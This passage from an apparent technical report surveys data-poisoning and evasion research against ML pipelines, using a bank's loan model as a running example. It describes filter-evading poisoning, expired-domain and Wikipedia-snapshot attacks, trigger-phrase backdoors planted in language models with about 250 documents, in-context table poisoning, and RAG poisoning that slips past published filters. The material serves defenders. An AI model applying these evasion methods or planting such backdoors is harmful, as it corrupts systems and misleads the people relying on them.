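L2 and slab rely on class averages, which a few records barely change, so an attacker can treat the filters' limits as fixed and search for poison that stays within them. The k-NN, SVD and loss filters depend much more on a few records, which an attacker can exploit by placing poisoned records close together. The k-NN score is the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. Six copies of the same strange loan each have five neighbours at distance zero, so they get the lowest possible score, however far they are from every genuine loan. Grouping also helps against the loss filter, because fitting a whole group of records reduces the model's total loss more than fitting a single odd one. Against SVD, a large enough group can become one of the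 dataset's main patterns.

An attacker can evade duplicate removal by adding a little random noise to each copy of a poisoned record. Koh and colleagues proved that an attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression needs only two distinct poisoned records, one in each class. Copies of these two can produce any model that many different poisoned records could, without using more records in total. The theorem assumes that F, the set of permitted records, is fixed and that its part for each class is convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted records in that class is also permitted. The L2, slab, loss and SVD checks all meet this convexity condition.

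Koh and colleagues used these ideas to build three attacks. The influence attack estimates how a small change to a poisoned record would alter the trained model, moves the record in the most harmful direction, and returns it to F whenever it leaves. This attack took 286 minutes to raise the model's error on a set of emails to 17%.

The KKT attack did this in 27 seconds. It starts by training a deliberately bad model, a decoy, on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of some test examples. The decoy makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data reasonably well. The attacker then looks for poison that leads ordinary training to the decoy. Training settles where the pulls of all the records on the parameters cancel out:

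Σ_clean ∇ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y) + Σ_poison ∇ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y) = 0

Each gradient ∇ℓ describes how one record would change the parameters. The equation again omits the term that keeps the parameters small. Once the decoy is fixed, the first sum is known, so the attacker only has to find permitted records that balance it. They can also require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy, so the loss filter keeps it.

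The min-max attack improves on the 2017 method. It repeatedly picks the record that the current model fits worst, choosing only from permitted records that the decoy model fits well.

### Results with 3% poison

Koh and colleagues ran the filters separately and counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage against every filter. The errors below are therefore those measured with the most protective filter.

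| Dataset | Training records | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

The image results come from the influence attack and the text results from min-max. On Enron, 3% amounts to about 124 emails. The attacks would have done just as well without the k-NN and SVD filters. The L2 filter was essential, because without it the attacker could have placed poisoned examples arbitrarily far away and changed the model at will. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points.

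Poisoning 3% of the data can add more than 20 points of error because one poisoned record can outweigh several clean ones during training. If training minimised the number of mistakes directly, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training data, or about 3.1 points here. But minimising that number is very hard, so programs minimise a smoother penalty instead. The support vector machine uses max(0, 1 − y · score), where y is +1 or −1. A record exactly on the boundary between the classes gets a penalty of 1, while one far on the wrong side, where y · score = −9, gets a penalty of 10.

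The filters weakened the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried but did not stop them. Earlier gradient-based attacks ignored the filters, so their poison was trivial to detect. Even after Koh and colleagues adapted one to stay within the L2 and slab limits, it could not raise the Enron error above 10%, which is still more than three times the normal rate. The min-max method from 2017 also reached 10.0%, because the loss filter caught much of its poison. Flipping labels alone did considerably less damage than the new attacks. A team that tested its filter against attacks that ignore it would have greatly overestimated its protection.

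### How much the attacker knew

Koh and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who sees the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and controls both the contents and the labels of the added records. The attacker doesn't know which of five filters the defender will use, so they prepare for all of them. A bank employee might have nearly this much knowledge and control, but a broker sees only their own clients' applications and can't mark a loan as "repaid" in the accounting system.

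The attacker may also be wrong about how the defender trains the model. Koh and colleagues reused the poisoned Enron emails against defenders who had changed the training program or the loss function. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage considerably. The loss filter's scores depend on the trained model, so an attacker who guesses the model wrongly also misjudges which records the filter will drop. But the attacker in these tests still had the clean training data, so the tests don't show what a broker could do.

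Under the L2 filter, more regularization generally led to more errors. Regularization is a common precaution that penalises large parameters, and engineers might expect it to limit the influence of any single record. But a strongly regularized model is less able to fit both the few poisoned records and the clean ones, so it loses some accuracy on the clean ones.

It is hard to say how the bank's loans would compare with these datasets. Koh and colleagues speculate that the texts were easier to attack because they had many more features and the classes were harder to separate. A loan table with 20 columns has few features, which should help the bank, but many borrowers who default look much like borrowers who repay, so the classes overlap far more than handwritten 1s and 7s do. The experiments used only linear models, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work on neural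 networks, where a different random starting point can make an attack fail.

The filters were automatic, and Koh and colleagues concede that the poison might still look strange to a human expert. For example, a poisoned Enron email is a list of word counts that may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. Someone who read 50 random emails from the poisoned set would have about a 77% chance of seeing at least one of the 124 poisoned ones, though they would still have to recognise it. This check takes little effort, but it weakens quickly as the poison gets rarer. If one email in a thousand is poisoned, the chance falls to 5%.

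### Testing the model instead of the data

The bank's second gate would probably have stopped the Enron attack. The attack raised the spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, which would fail any sensible accuracy test run on clean emails. Vassilev and colleagues say that attacks on overall performance are usually detectable because they cause a large drop in measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. They would still prefer to prevent such attacks during training, since by the time of the test the bank has already spent money training a useless model and must find the data that ruined it.

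Accuracy can hide the effect of poisoning when one outcome is rare. Suppose the bank tests each new model on 5,000 finished loans, of which 400 defaulted. The old model recognises 160 of the defaults and wrongly flags 110 good loans, so it makes 350 mistakes and its accuracy is 93%. An attacker then poisons the training data until the new model predicts "repaid" for everyone. It makes 400 mistakes, and its accuracy is 92%. With test sets of this size, two equally good models can easily differ by half a point by chance, so the bank might well tolerate a loss of one point and release a model that approves every applicant. The damage is obvious from recall, the share of defaults that the model recognises, which falls from 40% to zero.

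No such measure helps if the attack affects only cases that are missing from the test data. The 5,000 test loans don't include the attacker's cousin, and most likely don't include a loan of exactly €9,137 for a musical instrument. The poisoned model can therefore make the same decisions on all 5,000 loans as before and still approve the cousin or anyone who uses the trigger.

An attack on a whole district would barely change the overall test results. If 50 of the test loans come from the district and four of them defaulted, the old model might recognise two of the four and the poisoned model none. Those two extra mistakes would raise the overall error by 0.04 percentage points. The bank could test each district separately, but even without an attack, a model that recognises 40% of defaults everywhere would miss all four in about 13 of 100 such districts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

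Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that defending against poisoning aimed at a subpopulation is impossible in general. Vassilev and colleagues recommend combining sanitization with access controls and records of provenance to defend against targeted poisoning.

### Filters for targeted attacks and backdoors

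*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports a more optimistic result for attacks on neural networks that recognise images. The attacker makes tiny changes to a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%, so that the trained network misclassifies one particular target image. The changed images still look normal and have correct labels. To work, they must have gradients similar to the one the target image would have with the wrong label, so that they move the network's weights in the same direction.

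Tiny changes to an image are often not enough to make it an effective poison. Yang and colleagues examined 500 poisoned images in a network trained from scratch and found that only 8% of them were responsible for the attack's success. The share was around 90% when the defender trained only the last layer of an existing network. The effective images started out as different pictures and moved towards the target along different paths, so after a few rounds of training their gradients did not resemble each other's or those of their own class.

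Their defence, EPIC, is designed to detect this isolation. At intervals during training, it selects central examples in each class and assigns every other example to the one with the nearest gradient. It then drops any central example that has no others assigned to it. Yang and colleagues report that this made several leading attacks ineffective with a slight loss of accuracy. Dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence worked much worse, because it removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons.

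EPIC drops isolated examples, much as the k-NN filter does, and clustered poison defeated that filter. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but the leading attacks they name date from 2018 to 2021 and were not designed to evade EPIC. To evade it, an attacker would try to give several poisoned images similar gradients. Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is difficult when the attacker can change each image only slightly. A loan broker has no such restriction, because they can write twenty similar applications from scratch.

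Backdoors are another problem for filters. Some methods cluster the training examples by the neural network's internal response to them, which is meant to put examples with the trigger in their own cluster. Vassilev and colleagues report that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. An attacker who wants a lower risk of detection therefore has to accept a less reliable backdoor. Two of these filtering methods failed against backdoors in malware classifiers when the poisoned files had correct labels.

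A more basic difficulty is that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues showed in work summarised by Vassilev and colleagues. Suppose a music school guarantees its students' loans, which are always for €9,137 and always get repaid. The records would look the same as those of the musical-instrument backdoor, but the bank would want its model to learn from them. Khaddaj and colleagues could identify poisoned examples by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data. The bank could probably find out faster by asking the school whether it guarantees the loans.

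### Realistic errors chosen to do harm

Many pipelines repair doubtful records instead of dropping them, for example by replacing a missing income with the average. SAVAGE, the search tool from *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, measures how much harm realistic errors can do despite such repairs. The paper applies it to cleaning programs meant to fix accidental errors, not to security filters.

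The user chooses a type of error, such as missing values, and the largest share of records it may affect. SAVAGE then searches for a group of records in which these errors do the most damage. It tries columns one at a time, keeps the most harmful choices, and adds further columns to them. For each combination, it adjusts details such as the age range and the probability that a value goes missing. Each trial runs the whole pipeline and measures the resulting model on test data, so the search requires no knowledge of the pipeline's internals.

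In a set of diabetes records, SAVAGE hid values for people who had type 2 diabetes but no family history of diabetes and at most two recorded pregnancies. With errors in 10% of the records, the model's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.81, while error patterns that other researchers had written by hand only reduced it to 0.88. With errors in 30% of the records, F1 was 0.36 with SAVAGE's errors and 0.87 with the handwritten patterns. The handwritten patterns did not take the diagnosis into account.

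SAVAGE also did more damage than two published poisoning methods in a comparison that used census data on income, a cleaning program called BoostClean and logistic regression. The figures are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | 10% of records affected | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 random corruptions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
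| Back-gradient poisoning | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gradient cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The random errors did no more damage at 50% than at 10%, so a team that tests its cleaning program with random missing values will learn little about the program's worst case. The poisoning methods picked records at random, while SAVAGE targeted whole groups. All the errors in this comparison were missing values. In other experiments, wrong labels and skewed selection did more harm than the same share of missing values. With 15% of the census records affected, the AUC fell below 0.6 under every cleaning program that SAVAGE tested.

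These are large shares for an outsider to alter, as 10% of the bank's batch is 5,000 loans. A faulty export program or an employee with access to the database could more plausibly affect that many. The bank's schema limits missing incomes only for loans above €10,000, so someone could delete the incomes from 1,600 smaller loans that defaulted, or 3.2% of the batch, without breaking any rule. The pipeline would then fill the gaps with the average income of all borrowers. These defaulters would appear to have ordinary incomes, and the model would learn to underestimate the risk of a low income.

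The bank can't treat systematic gaps alone as a sign of tampering. In 398 public census tables, other columns predicted very well (F1 above 0.9) which values were missing in 91% of the columns that had gaps. An alarm for systematic gaps would therefore go off almost constantly.

SAVAGE lets users exclude scenarios that their validation checks would catch. A bank could enter its own schema as a restriction and search for the most harmful errors that still pass. A search on a sample of about 1% of a table with 3.2 million mortgage applications took less than 20 minutes and found error patterns that lowered the AUC by more than 0.15 on the full table. The search doesn't try every possibility, so finding only mildly harmful errors wouldn't prove that the schema is safe.

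## Do gates catch an attack that needs only a handful of records?

Koh and colleagues poisoned 3% of the Enron data, and the SAVAGE experiments altered at least 10% of the records. Outsiders can rarely control that much of a large dataset. Experiments since 2023 have shown that some attacks need far fewer records, in one case a thousand images out of 400 million. They have also shown that an attack on a single prediction may need only one row. Changing so few records barely affects the shares and averages that most gates measure.

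### Web pages that change after collection

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses, with a caption for each, instead of the pictures themselves, because storing the pictures would be expensive and sharing them could break copyright or privacy rules. People who want to train a model download the pictures later, sometimes after several years. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an outsider can use this delay. When an owner stops paying to renew a domain name, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the published list.

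In 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each of ten such datasets were on expired domains, with the largest shares in the oldest datasets. Not all of these domains were for sale, but for $60 Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. New datasets can have the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it on the day of its release.

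Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. Attempts to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They sent back an error message instead of a picture, and they found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack for real.

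Wikipedia is vulnerable for a different reason. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but people who train language models download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, which keeps any malicious text present when an article was copied, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. At the time of the study, copying of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. From these predictions and 18 months of data on how fast volunteers undo edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, provided nobody limited or banned the attacker's accounts. For other languages the median was 8.2%.

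Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The bank could also hold back new training records, but this helps only if someone reviews them during the wait.

### What a hash proves

Cryptographic hashes offer a more exact defence against the expired-domain attack. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short code H(x) from a file x. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The maintainer adds H(x) to the list when collecting the picture. The download program then computes H(x′) for the file it receives and discards the file unless H(x′) = H(x). This check needs no baseline or limit, so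 it works as well against one replaced picture as against a million.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular download program got an option to check them. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. LAION-5B, a larger collection, had come with hashes of the captions and web addresses, which can't show whether a picture has changed.

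The check also has a high false alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as before. The check would therefore discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available images, even though resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to cause a mismatch. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

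A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer hashed it, but not that its content was good at that time. If the maintainer hashes a Wikipedia snapshot that contains vandalised articles, those articles get valid hashes too. The same applies to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models, because nobody has a trusted original version of the web to compare it with. Hashing the bank's applications would have the same limits as Google's comparison of logged and training records. It would miss a broker's false details, and it would fail if an intruder could also replace the hashes.

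### 250 documents

Until recently, most research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

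Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. For the two smallest models, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

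Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues considered it successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict.

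With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at all four model sizes and increased perplexity by over 200. With 100 documents it failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

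A model that writes gibberish after a rare phrase is a nuisance rather than a serious danger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after the initial training. They left open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents, whether filters would remove the poison, and whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Their largest model was also far smaller than the largest language models in use. In a separate experiment, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

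*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly answers the question about survival. Backdoors from the initial training data survived three kinds of later training on clean data: imitation of good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Some of the poisoned documents stated the connection between trigger and response as a fact, and the model later acted on it. Such a document can consist entirely of normal sentences, unlike one with several hundred random tokens.

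### Why percentage limits miss them

If an attack always needs about the same number of documents, its poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows, while a limit expressed as a percentage allows more and more poisoned documents. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues had an average of 1,680 tokens, which gives the following figures:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed to reach 0.1% |
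|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A gate with a limit of 0.1% would be strict compared with the bank's, which allows changes of one percentage point. But an attacker targeting the largest model could insert more than 600 times as many poisoned documents as they need before those documents alone reached the 0.1% limit.

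Setting the limit low enough to catch 250 documents would cause constant false alarms. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents, and 10% of these are about sport. If the team collected another 260 million documents from the same sources, the share about sport would typically differ from 10% by about 0.002 percentage points by chance. The 250 documents can change the share by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Real web text also changes far more from month to month than it would by chance.

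Filters that score individual records have a related problem. If a team dropped the most unusual 5% of documents, as in the outlier filters of Koh and colleagues, it would discard 13 million documents and might still miss some of the 250 poisoned ones. A search for the trigger phrase would find them all, but the team doesn't know the phrase. It also can't identify the phrase by its rarity, because many harmless phrases appear on only a few hundred web pages.

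### What filters remove from web text

Developers of language models already discard most of the web pages they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training of an open language model, describes rules that remove pages with a lot of internal repetition or common spam phrases. It also describes three steps that delete, in turn, exact copies (found by comparing hashes of the text), near-identical pages (such as copies with a different header), and passages that recur in otherwise different pages. The developers remove duplicates to train more efficiently, although they cite evidence that pages with many copies tend to be of higher quality.

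Deduplication would probably have removed few of Souly and colleagues' documents, because each contained different random tokens and shared little with the others except the trigger. A filter for badly written text might have removed more.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how the filters for Olmo 3's training data handle a more natural kind of poison. They considered an attacker who uses an automated browser to post comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with short question-and-answer pairs, and ran the pages through the filters.

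| Stage | Share of pages that pass |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| Rules on web address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| English text | 40.4% |
| Quality score | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The share in each row refers to the pages that passed the row above. The last three filters together let through 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues found was not significant. The filters removed poisoned pages because they remove most pages with comments, poisoned or not. Graf and colleagues also ran a deduplication filter, which made no difference to the result.

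At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. If they chose only pages with comment sections and posted on all of them, about 6,300 would be enough. Automated software can post that many comments. The attacker can also test a comment's wording beforehand, because the filters are public. However, a 37-word comment on a long page may have less effect than one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which consisted largely of the trigger and gibberish, so it is too early to conclude that 250 comments could plant a backdoor.

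Graf and colleagues tested the effect of comments separately. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned with praise for one of two competing companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models became more likely to favour the praised company, but later training on clean conversations removed much of this effect, leaving about 40% in the smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. This is more reassuring than the backdoor finding in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, although a general preference for a company is a different kind of behaviour from a response to a fixed trigger.

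Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. According to Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison that makes a model write gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived. This is understandable, since a good rewrite preserves a text's claims.

Filters designed to find poison can do much better than general quality filters. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests one for captioned-image datasets, the kind that Carlini and colleagues attacked. After filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of 19 experiments, and at most 10% in 17. Poison can therefore be detectable even when it makes up a small share of the data, but the filter has to measure something that the poisoned examples have in common and that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack.

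### One copied row

A much smaller table can be even easier to poison. Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, use a set of labelled examples, called the context, at each prediction instead of training on it. If the bank used such a model with its finished loans as the context, a loan officer could copy a cousin's new application into the table, mark the copy "repaid", and then run the model on the original.

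Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, carried out this attack on two current models, TabICL and TabPFN, using 30 public datasets with numerical columns and two possible labels. The contexts had between 432 and 2,400 rows. Alparslan selected up to 50 target records from each dataset and, for each one, replaced one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target, all with the wrong label. The table below gives the share of correct predictions that became wrong.

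| Copies with the wrong label | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

Alparslan repeated the experiment with correctly labelled copies. These copies made only one correct prediction wrong in the entire study, and adding a single copy corrected about 80% of the predictions that had been wrong before. So the false labels caused the errors, not the copies themselves.

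The effect of a single copy varied a lot between datasets. On the "credit" dataset, which is closest to the bank's situation, one copy reversed only 3% of TabICL's correct predictions and 15% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 90% and 73%. A single false copy never reversed a prediction when the context already contained an identical record with the correct label, but few loan applicants have an exact double.

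The attack had almost no effect on other records. The AUC for the remaining test records changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.01 on any dataset. A gate that tests the model's overall performance would let this attack pass. So would a gate that measures shares of rows, since one row in 2,400 is 0.04% of the context.

In TabPFN, Alparslan could trace how one row has so much influence. The model gives every row j of the context a weight a_j, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that have it, so the prediction becomes wrong when

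a_copies + a_genuine > 0.5

where a_copies is the weight of the false copies and a_genuine the weight of the genuine rows that happen to have the same label. In the predictions that a single copy reversed, the genuine rows had an average weight of 11% before the attack. Afterwards the copy had 31% and the genuine rows had 45%. The copy alone would have lost the vote, but its presence made the model give more weight to genuine records with the same label. With three copies, the copies themselves had 72% of the weight.

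TabICL, which doesn't take a vote of this kind, converts each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that also depends on the context. A false copy turned the target's embedding towards the average embedding of the wrong class. The class averages barely moved, because the copy was one of many rows in the average. A check for shifts in these averages would therefore have detected almost nothing.

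Models that require training can be just as vulnerable. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned tables. One false copy reversed 99% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of CatBoost's. Both models combine many decision trees. It reversed only 2% for logistic regression, which fits one weight per column to all the rows together, so a single row has little influence. But logistic regression was the least accurate model without an attack.

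A false row affects a trained model only after the next retraining, so the bank can test the whole batch first. But some database products let a tabular foundation model read its context directly from a table that employees are still editing. The loan officer's false row then affects the next prediction, and the officer can delete it a minute later, so a nightly data unit test would find nothing wrong. Alparslan therefore recommends access controls, a check at prediction time, and a log of the context behind each decision.

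### Searching for duplicates before each prediction

Alparslan tested a check that searches the context before each prediction for a row whose features are all identical to the new record's, and raises an alarm if it finds one. The check has to run every time because the bank doesn't know which applicant an attacker has chosen. It found every false copy in the study without needing a model or a threshold.

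It also flagged 2% of ordinary records on average, since some datasets contain genuine duplicates. The false alarm rate was practically zero on 19 of the 30 datasets, including "credit", but 29% on one about mammography. Raising the alarm only when identical records have contradictory labels would miss most attacks, because the false copy is usually the only row identical to the new application.

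Alparslan chose exact copies because they are the most conspicuous form of the attack, and says that a merely similar row would escape the check. The loan officer could change the amount by one euro. The study doesn't measure how often slightly altered copies would still reverse a prediction, but such a small change is unlikely to weaken the attack on a model that gives the most weight to similar records.

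The bank could search for similar rows instead of identical ones, but it would have to choose a similarity threshold, and the false alarm rate would rise. Loans that resemble the new application are also the model's most useful inputs. Some of them will have surprising outcomes without having been manipulated, and removing those would make the model worse.

### Documents that a language model looks up

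Many language models search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. At the bank, an assistant might search the lending guidelines when an employee asks about the maximum term of a car loan. A search program picks the documents closest to the question, and the language model receives them along with the question. Someone who can add a document to the collection can therefore influence the answer without changing the model.

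Poisoning the documents that a model retrieves also takes very few records. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time, and later attacks needed only one. The rest of the collection is unchanged, so any statistic for the whole collection will look normal.

Most defences therefore check the handful of documents that the search returns. Some measure perplexity to find text that no person would write. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has a small language model draft an answer from each document and uses the draft to help decide whether to remove the document. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), poisoned medical records reached the model at a high rate despite four kinds of filter, which tested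 perplexity, similarity to the other results, and unusually high or low search scores. The perplexity filter failed because the altered texts kept the fluent style of clinical reports.

Good published results for such filters may also reflect how researchers wrote the poison. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations and found that in at least eight, the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the question at the start of every poisoned passage. Genuine documents seldom repeat a user's exact question, so a filter may detect this repetition, which an attacker could leave out, rather than the false claim.

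Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard, a published filter, and tested it on PoisonedRAG's passages with and without the question. When they deleted the question, the search still returned 93% of the passages, but RAGuard's AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and the share of poisoned passages it missed rose from 19% to 76%. The filter flagged about 10% of harmless documents across the study's four collections, so it was not especially lenient.

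Length can also reveal poisoned passages. In a medical collection, Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words until they were as long as the genuine ones. The filter from another published system, TrustRAG, caught all the poison before the padding but missed 83% afterwards. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter went from missing none to missing 99%, although its AUC was still 0.953. The poisoned passages still had higher suspicion scores than most genuine ones, but almost all of them now scored below the removal threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym lowered the threshold so that the filter flagged 5% of harmless documents, it missed 32% of the poison.

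A high AUC is weak evidence for a team choosing a filter. The team needs the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold it will use, but 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report a false alarm rate at the threshold they used. The team also needs a test with poison written by someone who knows the filter. When Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter this way, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got through.

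## Can validation before inference stop a manipulated input?

An evasion attack changes only the input that a finished model is about to process, so the model can also go wrong when all its training data and reference documents are clean. Batch statistics don't help against a single record. Validation before inference can check the record against written rules and stop it if it is malformed, impossible or self-contradictory. A false record that obeys every rule gets through, and since 2019 researchers have written programs that search for such records.

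### What rules can reject

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 attacks from 53 papers and describes what makes an altered table row realistic. Its values need the right types and ranges, and fields that depend on each other have to agree. Fields the attacker can't alter, such as a date of birth, have to stay the same.

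The bank's schema already covers types and ranges, so it rejects an income of "12k" or an age of 210. Rules that check whether fields agree can also use arithmetic. If an applicant lists a mortgage of €80,000, credit-card debts of €3,000 and total debts of €9,000, the fields contradict each other, because the total should be €83,000. An arithmetic rule flags an honest application only when somebody has made a mistake. Other rules depend on judgement. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a loan should not exceed a certain percentage of income. At the bank, this rule might turn away a pensioner with a small income and large savings.

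No rule can detect from one record whether someone has altered a date of birth. The bank would need to compare the date with an older record or an identity document.

A loan applicant fills in only some of the fields a credit model uses, and the lender's software calculates others from them, as Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *TabularBench*, a benchmark of attacks on neural networks for tables. If the lender adds up the debts itself, the total always matches the parts, even when some are false, so checking that they agree won't reveal the false ones. Rules about agreement between fields are more useful when records arrive with the calculations already done, for instance from a broker's software.

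### Why attacks on images produce broken records

Much of the research on evasion began with images. A typical attack adds a small change δ, with size ‖δ‖ below a limit ε, to an input x so that the model gets x + δ wrong. This suits images because a picture with slightly different pixel values is still a picture. The attack can therefore change every pixel a little, in whatever direction most increases the model's error.

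The values in a table row can't be changed so freely. Models often store a category as several columns of zeros and ones, which is called one-hot encoding. With the bank's five loan purposes, a car loan would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). An attack designed for images might change this to (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.1), which isn't a loan purpose. It might also set the number of monthly instalments to 36.4, or raise the total debts without raising any single debt.

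In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) trained a CatBoost model to recognise attacks in network traffic from four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The model classified 99.3% of 1,000 test records correctly. HopSkipJump, an attack from image research that needs only the model's answers, then changed 81.8% of the predictions. But it produced values as high as 247,739 in the connection-state columns, which should contain only zeros and ones, so even a very simple check would reject such records.

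Silva and colleagues also ran a version that repairs each record at the end. It rounds the byte count to a whole number, then sets the column with the largest value in each category to 1 and the others to 0. With these repairs, HopSkipJump changed 42.9% of the predictions. The share changed by Boundary Attack, another image method, dropped from 68.8% to 9.4%. The repair happens after the search has finished, so it can undo the change that misled the model.

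### Attacks that obey the rules

An attacker can do better by respecting the rules during the search for a manipulated input. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe how this approach developed. FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea presented in 2019, groups features that depend on each other into families. It changes the feature with the most influence on the model and then adjusts the rest of that feature's family. For example, an attack that adds packets to a connection also has to raise the total number of bytes.

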